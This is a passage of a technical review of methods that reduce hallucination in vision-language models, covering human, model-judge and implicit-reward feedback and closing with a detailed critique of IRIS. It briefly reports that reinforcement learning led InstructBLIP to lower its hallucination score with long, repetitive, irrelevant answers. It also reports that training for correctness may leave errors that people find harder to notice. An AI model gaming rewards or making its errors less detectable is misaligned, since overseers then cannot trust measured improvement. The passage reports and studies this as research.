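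Trained probes can also fail when the hidden states change. Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of the test images without altering the correct answers. The standard hidden-state probe's AUROC on POPE fell from 0.947 to 0.769 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and VIB-Probe's fell from 0.965 to 0.888. Training the model would also change its hidden states, in whatever direction raises the reward. Refitting the probe during training might help. Wang and Lai refit theirs every 100 images, but their model's weights never change.

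## Feedback from people and from other models

Two arguments for replacing external feedback with internal signals contain some truth but do not hold for external feedback in general. The first is that labels are too coarse to show fine differences between answers. The second is that a model cannot learn from corrections it would never have written itself.

### Corrections and labels from people

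LLaVA-RLHF, an early method, relied on annotators who ranked whole answers. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHF-V* that annotators often disagree about which of two long descriptions is better when each contains different mistakes, and that even a clear ranking does not show what the correct description would be. They asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong segments, then used the corrected answer as the preferred one in a preference pair and the original as the rejected one. Since the two texts differ only where there was an error, the model has few accidental differences in wording to learn from.

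The annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

Standard DPO would give the corrected words no more weight than the unchanged ones, so Yu and colleagues changed how it computes the log-probability of an answer:

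$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

$y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ contains the corrected ones, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma|y_c|$ keeps long answers from scoring higher. The paper uses $\gamma = 5$, so six corrected tokens in a 60-token answer carry 36% of the weight, compared with 10% if all tokens counted equally.

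Human annotators checked answers to 146 questions and found hallucinations in 74.7% of Muffin's answers and 55.5% of RLHF-V's. About half of that improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, an older collection of questions about images with human answers, which lowered the rate to 65.1% without any corrections. Standard DPO on the corrections reached 57.5%, only three more hallucinated answers than the weighted version, so the corrections mattered much more than the extra weight on them.

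Yu and colleagues also tested how strongly a familiar scene leads a model to invent objects. For living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, they compared hallucination rates for the scene's ten most common objects in pictures of that scene and in all test pictures. The rate was higher within the scene by 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. But RLHF-V invented these objects less often in both sets of pictures, and the relative increase was a little over 40% for both models. The training probably reduced errors in general without making the model less sensitive to what usually appears in a scene.

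People cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) trained a reward model to predict human labels. They created M-HalDetect, the dataset later used to test VIB-Probe. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% in a training course, labelled segments of descriptions written by the model InstructBLIP. The main labels were "accurate", "inaccurate" and "analysis" (for subjective interpretation).

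The reward model is InstructBLIP with a classifier in place of its output layer. It predicts a label at the last token of each sentence, and a sentence counts as inaccurate if any segment in it is inaccurate. Gunjal and colleagues scored a description by averaging the log-probabilities that each sentence is free of hallucination. They had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of an image and kept the one with the best score. In a human evaluation, this reduced hallucination by 55%. Training InstructBLIP directly on the segment labels, with a variant of DPO, reduced it by 41%.

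The reward model also reduced hallucination in other models, by 57% for mPLUG-Owl but only 15% for LLaVA when it was used to choose among 16 descriptions. An earlier version with just two labels, accurate and inaccurate, gave very high scores to analysis, so it favored descriptions with more interpretation and fewer checkable facts. Making analysis a separate class reduced the problem.

### Other models as checkers

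*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) replaces the annotators with two existing models. ChatGPT breaks each part of a sentence into atomic facts, the smallest claims it contains, and sorts them into claims about objects, attributes and relations. "A red bottle stands left of the carrots" would give the claims that there is a bottle, that the bottle is red, and that it is to the left of the carrots. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each claim against the image. If it rejects any claim of a given type, that part of the sentence gets a hallucination label for that type.

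Three separate reward models learn to predict the labels, one for each type. Jing and Du use them in proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a value network alongside the policy. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\sum_{l \in \{o,a,r\}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[t = T_i]\, w_l\, r_l^i$$

where $T_i$ is the last token of sentence part $i$, $r_l^i$ is its hallucination score for type $l$, and $w_l$ is the weight of that type. If the model gets a color wrong early in a long description, the penalty comes at the end of that part rather than at the end of the description.

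Jing and Du argue that a model makes fewer mistakes judging a short claim than writing a long answer. Self-asking depends on the same assumption and can fail when the scene strongly suggests an object that isn't there, so FGAIF's labels probably miss some hallucinations of that kind.

*RLAIF-V* (2024) also has an open model check answers claim by claim, but it uses the results to build preference pairs. The model being trained writes both answers in each pair, and the one with fewer detected errors is preferred. For LLaVA-1.5, the checker was LLaVA-NeXT, a stronger model from the same family. Training reduced hallucination on Object HalBench by 80.7%.

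In a second experiment, OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, was trained using its own verdicts on its answers. Hallucination on the same benchmark fell by 76.8%. RLAIF-V is usually classed as external feedback, but this setup is close to self-asking. The result suggests that a stronger checker is not always necessary.

### Corrections from GPT-4V

When a model writes both halves of a preference pair, both can contain the same hallucination, and the comparison then gives the model little reason to drop it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, address this with OPA-DPO, which has GPT-4V correct the model's answers. The method has four steps:

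1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the answer and a target answer. It scores the severity of hallucination in each sentence, labels each mistake as an image-recognition or language error, and rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target answers and the corrected answers makes both more probable. The resulting model becomes the reference model for the last step.
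4. DPO trains the model to prefer the target and corrected answers to its original one, and GPT-4V's severity scores set the weight of each sentence in the comparison with the corrected answer.

The target answers are the preferred answers from the RLAIF-V data, so models wrote and selected them too. On AMBER, OPA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 34.7% to 11.6%, while coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. Yang and colleagues say the trained models avoid uncertain claims and so sometimes leave out details.

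OPA-DPO also uses an internal signal. Part of its loss compares the probability of a good answer given the original image with its probability when 30% of the pixels are masked. Training increases this difference relative to the reference model. Without this part of the loss, LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER CHAIR rose from 2.2% to 5.1%, and the share of responses stuck in repetition rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. OPA-DPO's success therefore depends partly on the model's own probabilities, which makes it an imperfect example of what external feedback can do alone.

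### Rewards from a language-model judge

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every new answer, and a language model can supply one without seeing the image. In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a caption before it reasons about a question. A separate language model then receives the caption and the question. The caption gets a positive reward if this second model answers correctly, and zero otherwise. This encourages captions that contain the information needed to answer the question, but an invented object doesn't reduce the reward unless it changes the answer. A poor caption can also be rewarded if the language model can guess the answer from the question alone.

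Zhang and colleagues used a language-model judge to train on MMMC, their dataset of prompts that contradict the image. To build it, they took images and questions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and had GPT-4o-mini replace an object, attribute or relation in each question with one that conflicts with the image. The language model wrote the correct answers without the image, using only the information that the substituted detail was absent. Human annotators then checked the results. The dataset has 20,000 examples, including 2,000 for testing.

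The researchers compared three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The second was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. The third was reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples, in which Llama-3.3-70B compared each finished answer with the correct one and gave a reward of +1 if they matched and −1 if they did not.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o models graded the test answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that the GPT-4o models graded as hallucinated, because Llama also supplied the training reward and its grades are therefore less independent.

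| Model | Before training | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest hallucination rate for every model but was the least stable method. Across three runs, the standard deviation was between 2 and 5 points for four of the models and 18 points for InstructBLIP. During training, InstructBLIP started to write long, repetitive and irrelevant answers, and its average quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4, so its lower hallucination rate is not a real improvement. The prompt made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse, while GPT-4o hallucinated on 57% of the questions with or without it.

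Because every MMMC question contradicts its image, a model could score well by rejecting whatever a question assumes. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on nine general benchmarks and found little change for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, so those two probably weren't doing this. InstructBLIP lost about three-quarters of its performance on two of the benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

Preference pairs can address the same problem. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, had GPT-4o-mini write false statements about images and placed them before ordinary questions. They used the model's mistaken answers as the rejected responses and accurate descriptions as the preferred ones. Both MMMC and this method rely on someone or something outside the model to determine that the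 prompt is wrong, whereas an internal signal would have to detect the contradiction on its own.

### Hallucinations that people miss

Human feedback can correct only the errors that people notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice them by asking 65 volunteers to judge whether a text matched an image. Five volunteers judged each item independently, and a wrong answer or no answer within 20 seconds counted as an error.

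The researchers classified a hallucination as obvious if at least four of the five volunteers judged it correctly. They classified it as elusive if at most two did, or if three did and the median response took more than 12 seconds. For example, calling the sky "clear and cloudless" in a picture with visible clouds is an obvious hallucination, while calling a boat "wooden" when its material is hard to make out is an elusive one. The dataset, ITHV, has 1,114 obvious hallucinations, 715 elusive ones and 899 examples without a hallucination.

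The ITHV dataset is better evidence about quick human checks, such as an ordinary user's, than about human feedback in general. Its volunteers were members of the public working against the clock, while the annotators for M-HalDetect had passed a training course. The ITHV numbers therefore do not show how often careful annotators would fail. The categories are also noisy because each item has only five judgements. If 70% of people would catch an error, there is about a one-in-six chance that at most two of five volunteers catch it.

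Pang and colleagues use the volunteers' accuracy to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Their method, DAPO-V, extends DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers with too little variation in correctness. Let $a_i$ be the share of volunteers who judged item $i$ correctly, and let $C$ be 1 if the model's answer agrees with the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is

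$$R = C - \frac{\lambda}{p_H}(1 - a_i)(1 - C)$$

where $p_H$ is the share of training examples with human accuracy data and $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda/p_H = 1$. A correct answer always earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0 if all five volunteers judged the item correctly and −0.8 if only one did. During training, $\lambda$ rises when the weighted error rate exceeds a set limit and falls when the rate is below it.

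GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the extra penalty, because all answers to one question share the same $a_i$ and can earn only two different rewards. DAPO-V therefore subtracts the group mean but does not divide:

$$A_{ij} = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{p_H}(1 - a_i)\right)(C_{ij} - \bar{C}_i)$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correctness of answer $j$ and $\bar{C}_i$ is the group's average. Questions that people find difficult thus produce larger updates.

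DAPO-V raised accuracy on elusive hallucinations by 5.8 to 9.7 points over DAPO across three models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on elusive hallucinations rose from 58.9% to 64.7%, while accuracy on obvious ones stayed almost the same. The benefit for ordinary captions was small. For all three models, the share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object differed by less than one point between the two methods.

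Pang and colleagues also asked ten people to judge sentences with hallucinations from different versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, without telling them which version wrote each one. The participants detected 70% of the hallucinations from the untrained model, 60% from the DAPO model and 77.2% from the DAPO-V model. Training for correctness alone may leave errors that are harder for people to notice, although the test used only 100 sentences per version and one model. An internal reward could have the same effect, because training may remove obvious errors first. CHAIR would not show this, since it counts obvious and subtle errors equally.

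### Do labels discard fine differences?

A preference label records which answer is better but not by how much. If one answer has one error, the label is the same whether the other has two errors or ten. Other external labels also lose information. FGAIF gives a sentence part the same label for one false attribute as for three, and MMMC's judge gives −1 to both slightly wrong and completely wrong answers.

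Some external labels are coarse, but many external methods give finer scores. Gunjal and colleagues' reward model gives each description a continuous score. FGAIF scores every part of a sentence for three kinds of error, and in OPA-DPO, GPT-4V rates the severity of each sentence's errors.

Standard DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so it discards the size of the difference between their scores, even when a continuous internal score selects the preferred answer. Keeping that information requires including the score in the loss or using it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Small differences in the score are useful only if they reflect real differences in accuracy.

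### Can a model learn corrections it would not have written?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot learn a preferred answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability. This would be a serious problem for corrections from people or GPT-4V, and it would favor methods that rank the model's own answers. The argument starts from the formula for the optimal policy, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents as the key idea of the method. For two answers to the same input, $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

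$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model assigns zero probability to the preferred answer $y_w$, the right-hand side is zero for any finite reward, so the optimal policy can never generate that answer. Yang and colleagues make the same point using the KL divergence, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which becomes infinite if the policy assigns such an answer any nonzero probability.

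The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, though, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in OPA-DPO, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The KL penalty also grows slowly. If training raises an answer's probability from $e^{-100}$ under the reference model to 1%, the KL divergence increases by about 0.95, which reduces the reward by less than 0.1.

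A long answer has a tiny probability even when the model wrote it. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. A corrected answer shares most of its tokens with the original, so only a few tokens are likely to be much less probable than those the model wrote.

Yang and colleagues add a second argument, about the size of DPO's updates. The loss multiplies each pair's update by the weight

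$$\beta\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and both logarithms are zero. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the weight is $\beta/2$ for every pair, however improbable the preferred answer is. Yang and colleagues accept this but claim that after one update, the implicit reward of an off-policy answer becomes so large that the weight drops towards zero.

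That does not always follow. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 1% of $\beta$ only when the two log-ratios differ by about 46. If the preferred answer accounted for the whole change, the average log-probability per token in a 100-token answer would have to rise by 0.46. Yang and colleagues measured this average on 200 heavily revised answers and found that it barely changed after DPO without the fine-tuning step. Vanishing weights are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the model failed to learn those answers. DPO may instead have lowered the probability of the rejected answers, which can reduce the loss without making the corrections more likely.

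The argument can still hold in extreme cases. An answer with a low enough starting probability could become $e^{46}$ times more likely and still be too rare for the model to write, and by then its updates would be very small. This is more likely to happen with text in a completely different style than with a lightly edited version of the model's own answer.

The experiments show that models can learn from outside corrections, although the fine-tuning step helps considerably. DPO alone lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 34.7% to 22.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.8% to 27.5% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Adding the fine-tuning step brought the rates down to 11.6% and 12.8%. Fine-tuning alone lowered the smaller model's rate to 23.2% and slightly increased its coverage. However, the fine-tuning step adds two rounds of training at a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO step,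 so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than from making the data on-policy.

Methods that use outside feedback can also train on on-policy data. RLAIF-V ranks pairs of answers that the current model wrote, and OPA-DPO uses the model's own answers as the rejected half of each pair. The limitation that Yang and colleagues identify in RLAIF-V would also apply to an internal signal that ranks such pairs. If the model invents a handbag in every answer it samples, ranking those answers cannot produce an example without the handbag, but a correction from a person or GPT-4V can.

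## Scoring answers by log-probability with and without the image

IRIS builds preference pairs from a model's own answers. It scores each answer by its implicit reward, once with the image and once without, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. No person or second model compares the answers, but human-written corrections influence the scores because the model first trains on those corrections. Li and colleagues posted the method in February 2026, and it appeared at ICML later that year.

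### One round of training

Li and colleagues start from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. They fine-tune both on 5,700 samples from the RLHF-V dataset, about four times the 1,400 corrected answers in the original RLHF-V experiments. This warm-up raises the probability of each corrected answer without comparing it with the uncorrected one.

The fine-tuned model then writes five answers to each of the same 5,700 prompts, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words somewhat more likely. IRIS scores the five answers, pairs the best with the worst, filters the pairs and trains the model on them for two epochs. The updated model writes five new answers to each prompt, and a second round of the same steps produces the final model. One round takes about 2.5 hours on eight GPUs.

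An implicit reward compares two versions of a model, so each round needs an older version for scoring. DPO needs a reference model too, and IRIS uses a different one:

| Round | Model that writes the answers | Older model used for scoring | Frozen reference during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 | Original LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 |
| 2 | Model after round 1 | Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 | Model after round 1 |

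The frozen reference would not work for scoring. It is an exact copy of the model that wrote the answers, so every log-ratio would be zero.

### Two rewards and a penalty

Let $\pi$ be the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the older model. IRIS averages the log-probability of an answer over its tokens:

$$\ell_\pi(y \mid v, x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

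The image-conditioned reward is the difference between the two models when both receive the image $v$. The text-only reward is the same difference when both receive only the prompt, written here with $\varnothing$ in place of the image:

$$r_{\text{image}} = \ell_\pi(y \mid v, x) - \ell_{\text{old}}(y \mid v, x), \qquad r_{\text{text}} = \ell_\pi(y \mid \varnothing, x) - \ell_{\text{old}}(y \mid \varnothing, x)$$

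The combined score subtracts a penalty when the text-only reward is the larger of the two:

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma \max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}), \qquad \gamma = 0.7$$

Li and colleagues call this Rectified Visual Guidance. They reason that if an answer gains more probability without the image than with it, the model is probably relying on its language prior.

Scoring one answer takes four log-probabilities, because each of two models scores it with and without the image. That makes 20 per prompt and 114,000 per round. Computing them is faster than sampling because the text already exists, so the model can process all its tokens at once.

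Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from winning just because they are long. If a 20-token answer gains 0.12 per token and a 60-token answer gains 0.05, the totals are 2.4 and 3.0, so the longer answer would win on the sum, while the shorter one wins on the average. But averaging also dilutes errors. An invented object that lowers an answer's total by 2.4 lowers the average by 0.12 in a 20-token answer and by only 0.04 in a 60-token answer. Li and colleagues go too far in claiming that, after normalization, only the quality of visual grounding determines which answer wins, and their own pipeline adds a separate length filter.

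### An example with three answers

Suppose a photograph shows a laptop and a cup on a desk, and the model writes three answers instead of five. Answer A mentions the laptop and the cup, B adds a computer mouse that is not there, and C mentions only the laptop. With invented rewards, the scores are:

| Answer | $r_{\text{image}}$ | $r_{\text{text}}$ | $r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}$ | Penalty | $S$ |
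|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.025 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.02 |

A reward of 0.12 means that, on average, the newer model gives each token about 1.13 times the probability the older model does. For a 50-token answer, this makes the probability of the whole answer about 400 times as high.

By $r_{\text{image}}$ alone, B is preferred and C is rejected, so training would make the invented mouse more likely. With the penalty, A is preferred and B is rejected, so training makes the mouse less likely. The result depends on $\gamma$. A scores above B once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.12, but B scores below C only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.52. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the pair would be A over C, which leaves out B, the answer with the mouse.

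Answer C has the most favorable gap between the two rewards, but this doesn't raise its score because the penalty can only lower scores. Standard DPO also doesn't use the size of A's lead over B.

### Filtering the pairs

Before training, IRIS drops pairs if the two answers are effectively identical or one is invalid. On prompts that ask for a description, if the preferred answer may have won because of its length, IRIS replaces it with the human-corrected answer from the RLHF-V data. It makes the same replacement when the ranking of a pair clearly conflicts with the corrected answer.

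Li and colleagues call these steps internal to the training pipeline because no outside evaluator runs during them. But the replacement text is still human feedback, and pairs that contain it are no longer fully on-policy. The paper does not define the length and conflict tests precisely or report how many pairs they change, so it is hard to judge how much of the training data the model generated and ranked by itself.

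### Three losses

The training loss has three terms. For an answer $y$ and an image $v$, let $R(y \mid v)$ be the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the frozen reference give to the answer. The first term is standard DPO on the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta R(y_w \mid v) - \beta R(y_l \mid v)\big)$$

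The visual term keeps the answer the same and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta R(y_w \mid v) - \beta R(y_w \mid \tilde{v})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{v}$ is a noisy copy of the image. To make it, Li and colleagues use the procedure that diffusion models use to corrupt their training images, stopped at step 500 of 1,000:

$$\tilde{v} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\; v + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

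The value of $\bar{\alpha}$ depends on the noise schedule, which the paper does not specify. Under a common linear schedule, the image would have a weight of about 0.28 and the noise about 0.96, which leaves coarse shapes but little detail.

The policy can lower the visual term by making the preferred answer more likely with the clear image or less likely with the noisy one. Both changes make the answer's probability depend more on the image, whether or not the answer is correct. If the preferred answer mentions a mouse that isn't in the image, this term trains the model to associate the mouse with the clear image.

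The third term, the anchor, addresses a known weakness of DPO, which rewards only the gap between two answers. Suppose that during training $R$ falls to −5 for the preferred answer and −25 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The anchor penalizes this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta R(y_w \mid v) - \delta\big)$$

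With the margin $\delta$ at zero, the anchor loss in this example would rise from 0.69 to 0.97. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$, with $\lambda = 1$.

### What the human corrections contribute

In the first round, $r_{\text{image}}$ measures how much the warm-up raised the probability of an answer. It is an internal signal, but it largely reflects the human corrections in RLHF-V. Li and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, saying that the score can rank visually accurate answers above hallucinated ones because of the warm-up. They cite theoretical work that connects ordinary fine-tuning with implicit rewards.

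The warm-up teaches the model the style of the corrected answers as well as their accuracy. Fine-tuning makes their typical length, vocabulary and level of detail more likely, so an inaccurate answer in that style could earn a higher reward than an accurate one in LLaVA's usual style.

IRIS also scores answers to the same prompts it used in the warm-up. When the model scores a description of the desk, it has already trained on a corrected answer about that photograph. If it has memorized an answer that mentions a laptop and a cup, the score can reflect a person's knowledge of the image as well as the model's own perception. The score may therefore be more accurate on these 5,700 prompts than on new images. A fair test would run the warm-up on one half of the data and build the pairs from the other half.

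In the second round, the score measures what the model learned in the first. If the first round's pairs favored answers with an invented object, the updated model gives those answers more probability than the fine-tuned model does, and $r_{\text{image}}$ rewards them again. Errors can build up this way, although sampling new answers also gives the model a chance to correct mistakes left from the first round.

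Li and colleagues make more careful claims in the ICML abstract than in the preprint's. In the preprint, they claim that implicit rewards "preserve full information density" and that training on self-generated pairs "eliminates learnability gaps". In the ICML abstract, they claim only to preserve "fine-grained preference information", drop the claim about eliminating gaps, and mention the warm-up. They still say that IRIS needs no external feedback "during preference alignment", which is accurate only if the warm-up and the human-corrected replacements don't count.

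### What the penalty measures

The penalty seems to catch answers that are likely without the image, but the algebra gives it a different meaning. Let $D$ be the visual dependence of an answer, measured as its average log-probability with the image minus its average log-probability without it. Rearranging the two rewards gives

$$r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}} = D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{new}}$$

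The penalty therefore starts once training has made the answer less dependent on the image than before. An answer that relied on the language prior from the beginning can go unpenalized. The table shows two hypothetical answers to the same prompt, with average log-probabilities per token.

| | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, with image | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Older model, without image | −0.62 | −1.60 |
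| Newer model, with image | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Newer model, without image | −0.55 | −1.20 |
| $r_{\text{image}}$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $r_{\text{text}}$ | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Visual dependence in the newer model | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| $S$ | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Answer E is almost as likely without the image as with it, while F's probability depends strongly on the image. IRIS still ranks E above F, because the warm-up increased F's probability more without the image than with it. An accurate answer could be ranked lower for this reason if its wording resembles the corrections. Without the image, the model has only the prompt and the preceding words, so learning the usual style of the corrections could raise the answer's text-only probability a lot.

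### Constants that do not cancel

The penalty also compares rewards from two different inputs, so their unknown $\log Z$ constants do not cancel. In units of $\beta$, the gap between the underlying rewards of an answer is

$$|y|\,(r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}) + \log Z(\varnothing, x) - \log Z(v, x)$$

The underlying rewards are therefore usually unequal at the point where IRIS starts its penalty, which is where $r_{\text{text}}$ equals $r_{\text{image}}$. The theoretical formula that Li and colleagues cite has an equivalent term, a value $V^*(s)$ that depends on the context. They define the contexts with and without the image as different states, but their score omits this term.

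Leaving it out shifts the starting point of the penalty, which can change which answer scores highest. If the penalty in the desk example should start only when $r_{\text{text}}$ exceeds $r_{\text{image}}$ by 0.20, B's score becomes 0.115. A still scores highest, but C becomes the rejected answer. If the penalty should start at 0.30, B gets no penalty and scores highest, as it did by $r_{\text{image}}$ alone.

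Length normalization divides by the number of tokens, which turns the constant into $\log Z / |y|$, so it no longer cancels exactly even between two answers to the same input if their lengths differ. One possible fix is to compare each answer's gap with the average gap of the five answers to the same prompt. This removes most of the shift if the answers are about the same length. In the desk example, the ranking would stay the same, with A first and B last.

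### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

A more general problem affects both $r_{\text{image}}$ and $r_{\text{text}}$. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of turning a language model into a reward model, using the same initial models, preference pairs and loss for both. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden state at the end of the answer. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the trained model and its reference model.

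In one experiment, they trained four small models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then paraphrased the statements. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

The cause lies in the softmax function. Words compete for probability, so raising one word lowers its alternatives, including synonyms. Razin and colleagues derive how training on a token $a$ in one answer changes the log-probability of a token $b$ in another. If the hidden states stay fixed, the change is proportional to the similarity of the two hidden states multiplied by

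$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(b) - q(a) + \sum_{w} p(w)\,q(w)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the next-word probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$. Suppose both positions have the same probabilities, 0.5 for "sofa", 0.4 for "couch" and 0.1 for a third word. Training on "sofa" gives $\rho = 0.42$ for "sofa" and $\rho = -0.48$ for "couch", so the implicit reward of "couch" falls even though the two words mean the same thing. An explicit model avoids this if its hidden states for the two words are similar, because its reward depends on the answer only through the hidden state.

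The researchers also tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. The table gives the models' average accuracy at ranking pairs of answers.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
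| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were clearly better in one case, when chat-trained models ranked answers about mathematics and code. They are therefore weak mainly on changes in wording, not on all unfamiliar data.

Razin and colleagues ruled out the explanation that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy on new graphs but could not write a single correct route. The reference model did not explain the gap either, since removing it from the reward did not close the gap.

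### How far sampling from the model helps

IRIS avoids part of this problem because it scores answers from one model, which vary less in vocabulary and style than answers from several models. But in the first round, the reward comes from training on corrected answers that are worded differently from LLaVA's own samples, the kind of shift that caused problems in Razin and colleagues' work. If the corrected answer says "sofa" and the model writes "couch", the model's answer can lose reward even though it is accurate.

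In the second round, the reward's training data more closely matches the answers it scores. The reward then comes from training on pairs that mostly contain the fine-tuned model's own answers, and it scores answers from a slightly updated version of that model. Even a perfect match might not be enough, since the implicit reward models trained on chat were about 10 points less accurate than the explicit ones on data of the same kind.

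These percentages do not transfer directly to IRIS because Razin and colleagues studied text-only models trained on preference pairs, while the first-round reward in IRIS comes from fine-tuning a vision-language model on single answers. The competition between words still applies, since fine-tuning on "sofa" also takes probability from "couch".

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) tested raw log-probability, with no reference model, on VL-RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. On the hallucination questions, Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters picked the right answer 59.8%, 52.2% and 55.4% of the time. A linear layer on the hidden states of the same frozen models, trained to prefer real captions to altered ones, reached 76–77%.

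That test compares answers from other models. The same study also used log-probability to choose among 16 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote to hard questions about images. This was 9.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, and the trained layers did not do significantly better. Log-probability may be more useful for ranking one model's samples than for comparing answers from different models, though questions with definite answers are an easier case than long captions.

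### Pairs that are right on average

Li and colleagues accept that their score sometimes picks the wrong winner, and that both answers in a pair can contain the same hallucination. They argue that training can still work if the preferred answer is better on average, an idea they take from the "delta learning hypothesis" of Geng and colleagues (2025). Let $s^*(y)$ be the true visual accuracy of an answer. Their assumption is

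$$\mathbb{E}\big[s^*(y_w) - s^*(y_l)\big] \ge \delta > 0$$

(This $\delta$ is unrelated to the margin in the anchor loss.) They then prove that a small enough training step increases the log-probability gap $m$ between the two answers. With a learning rate $\eta$ and DPO's weight $w$ for the pair, the new gap is approximately

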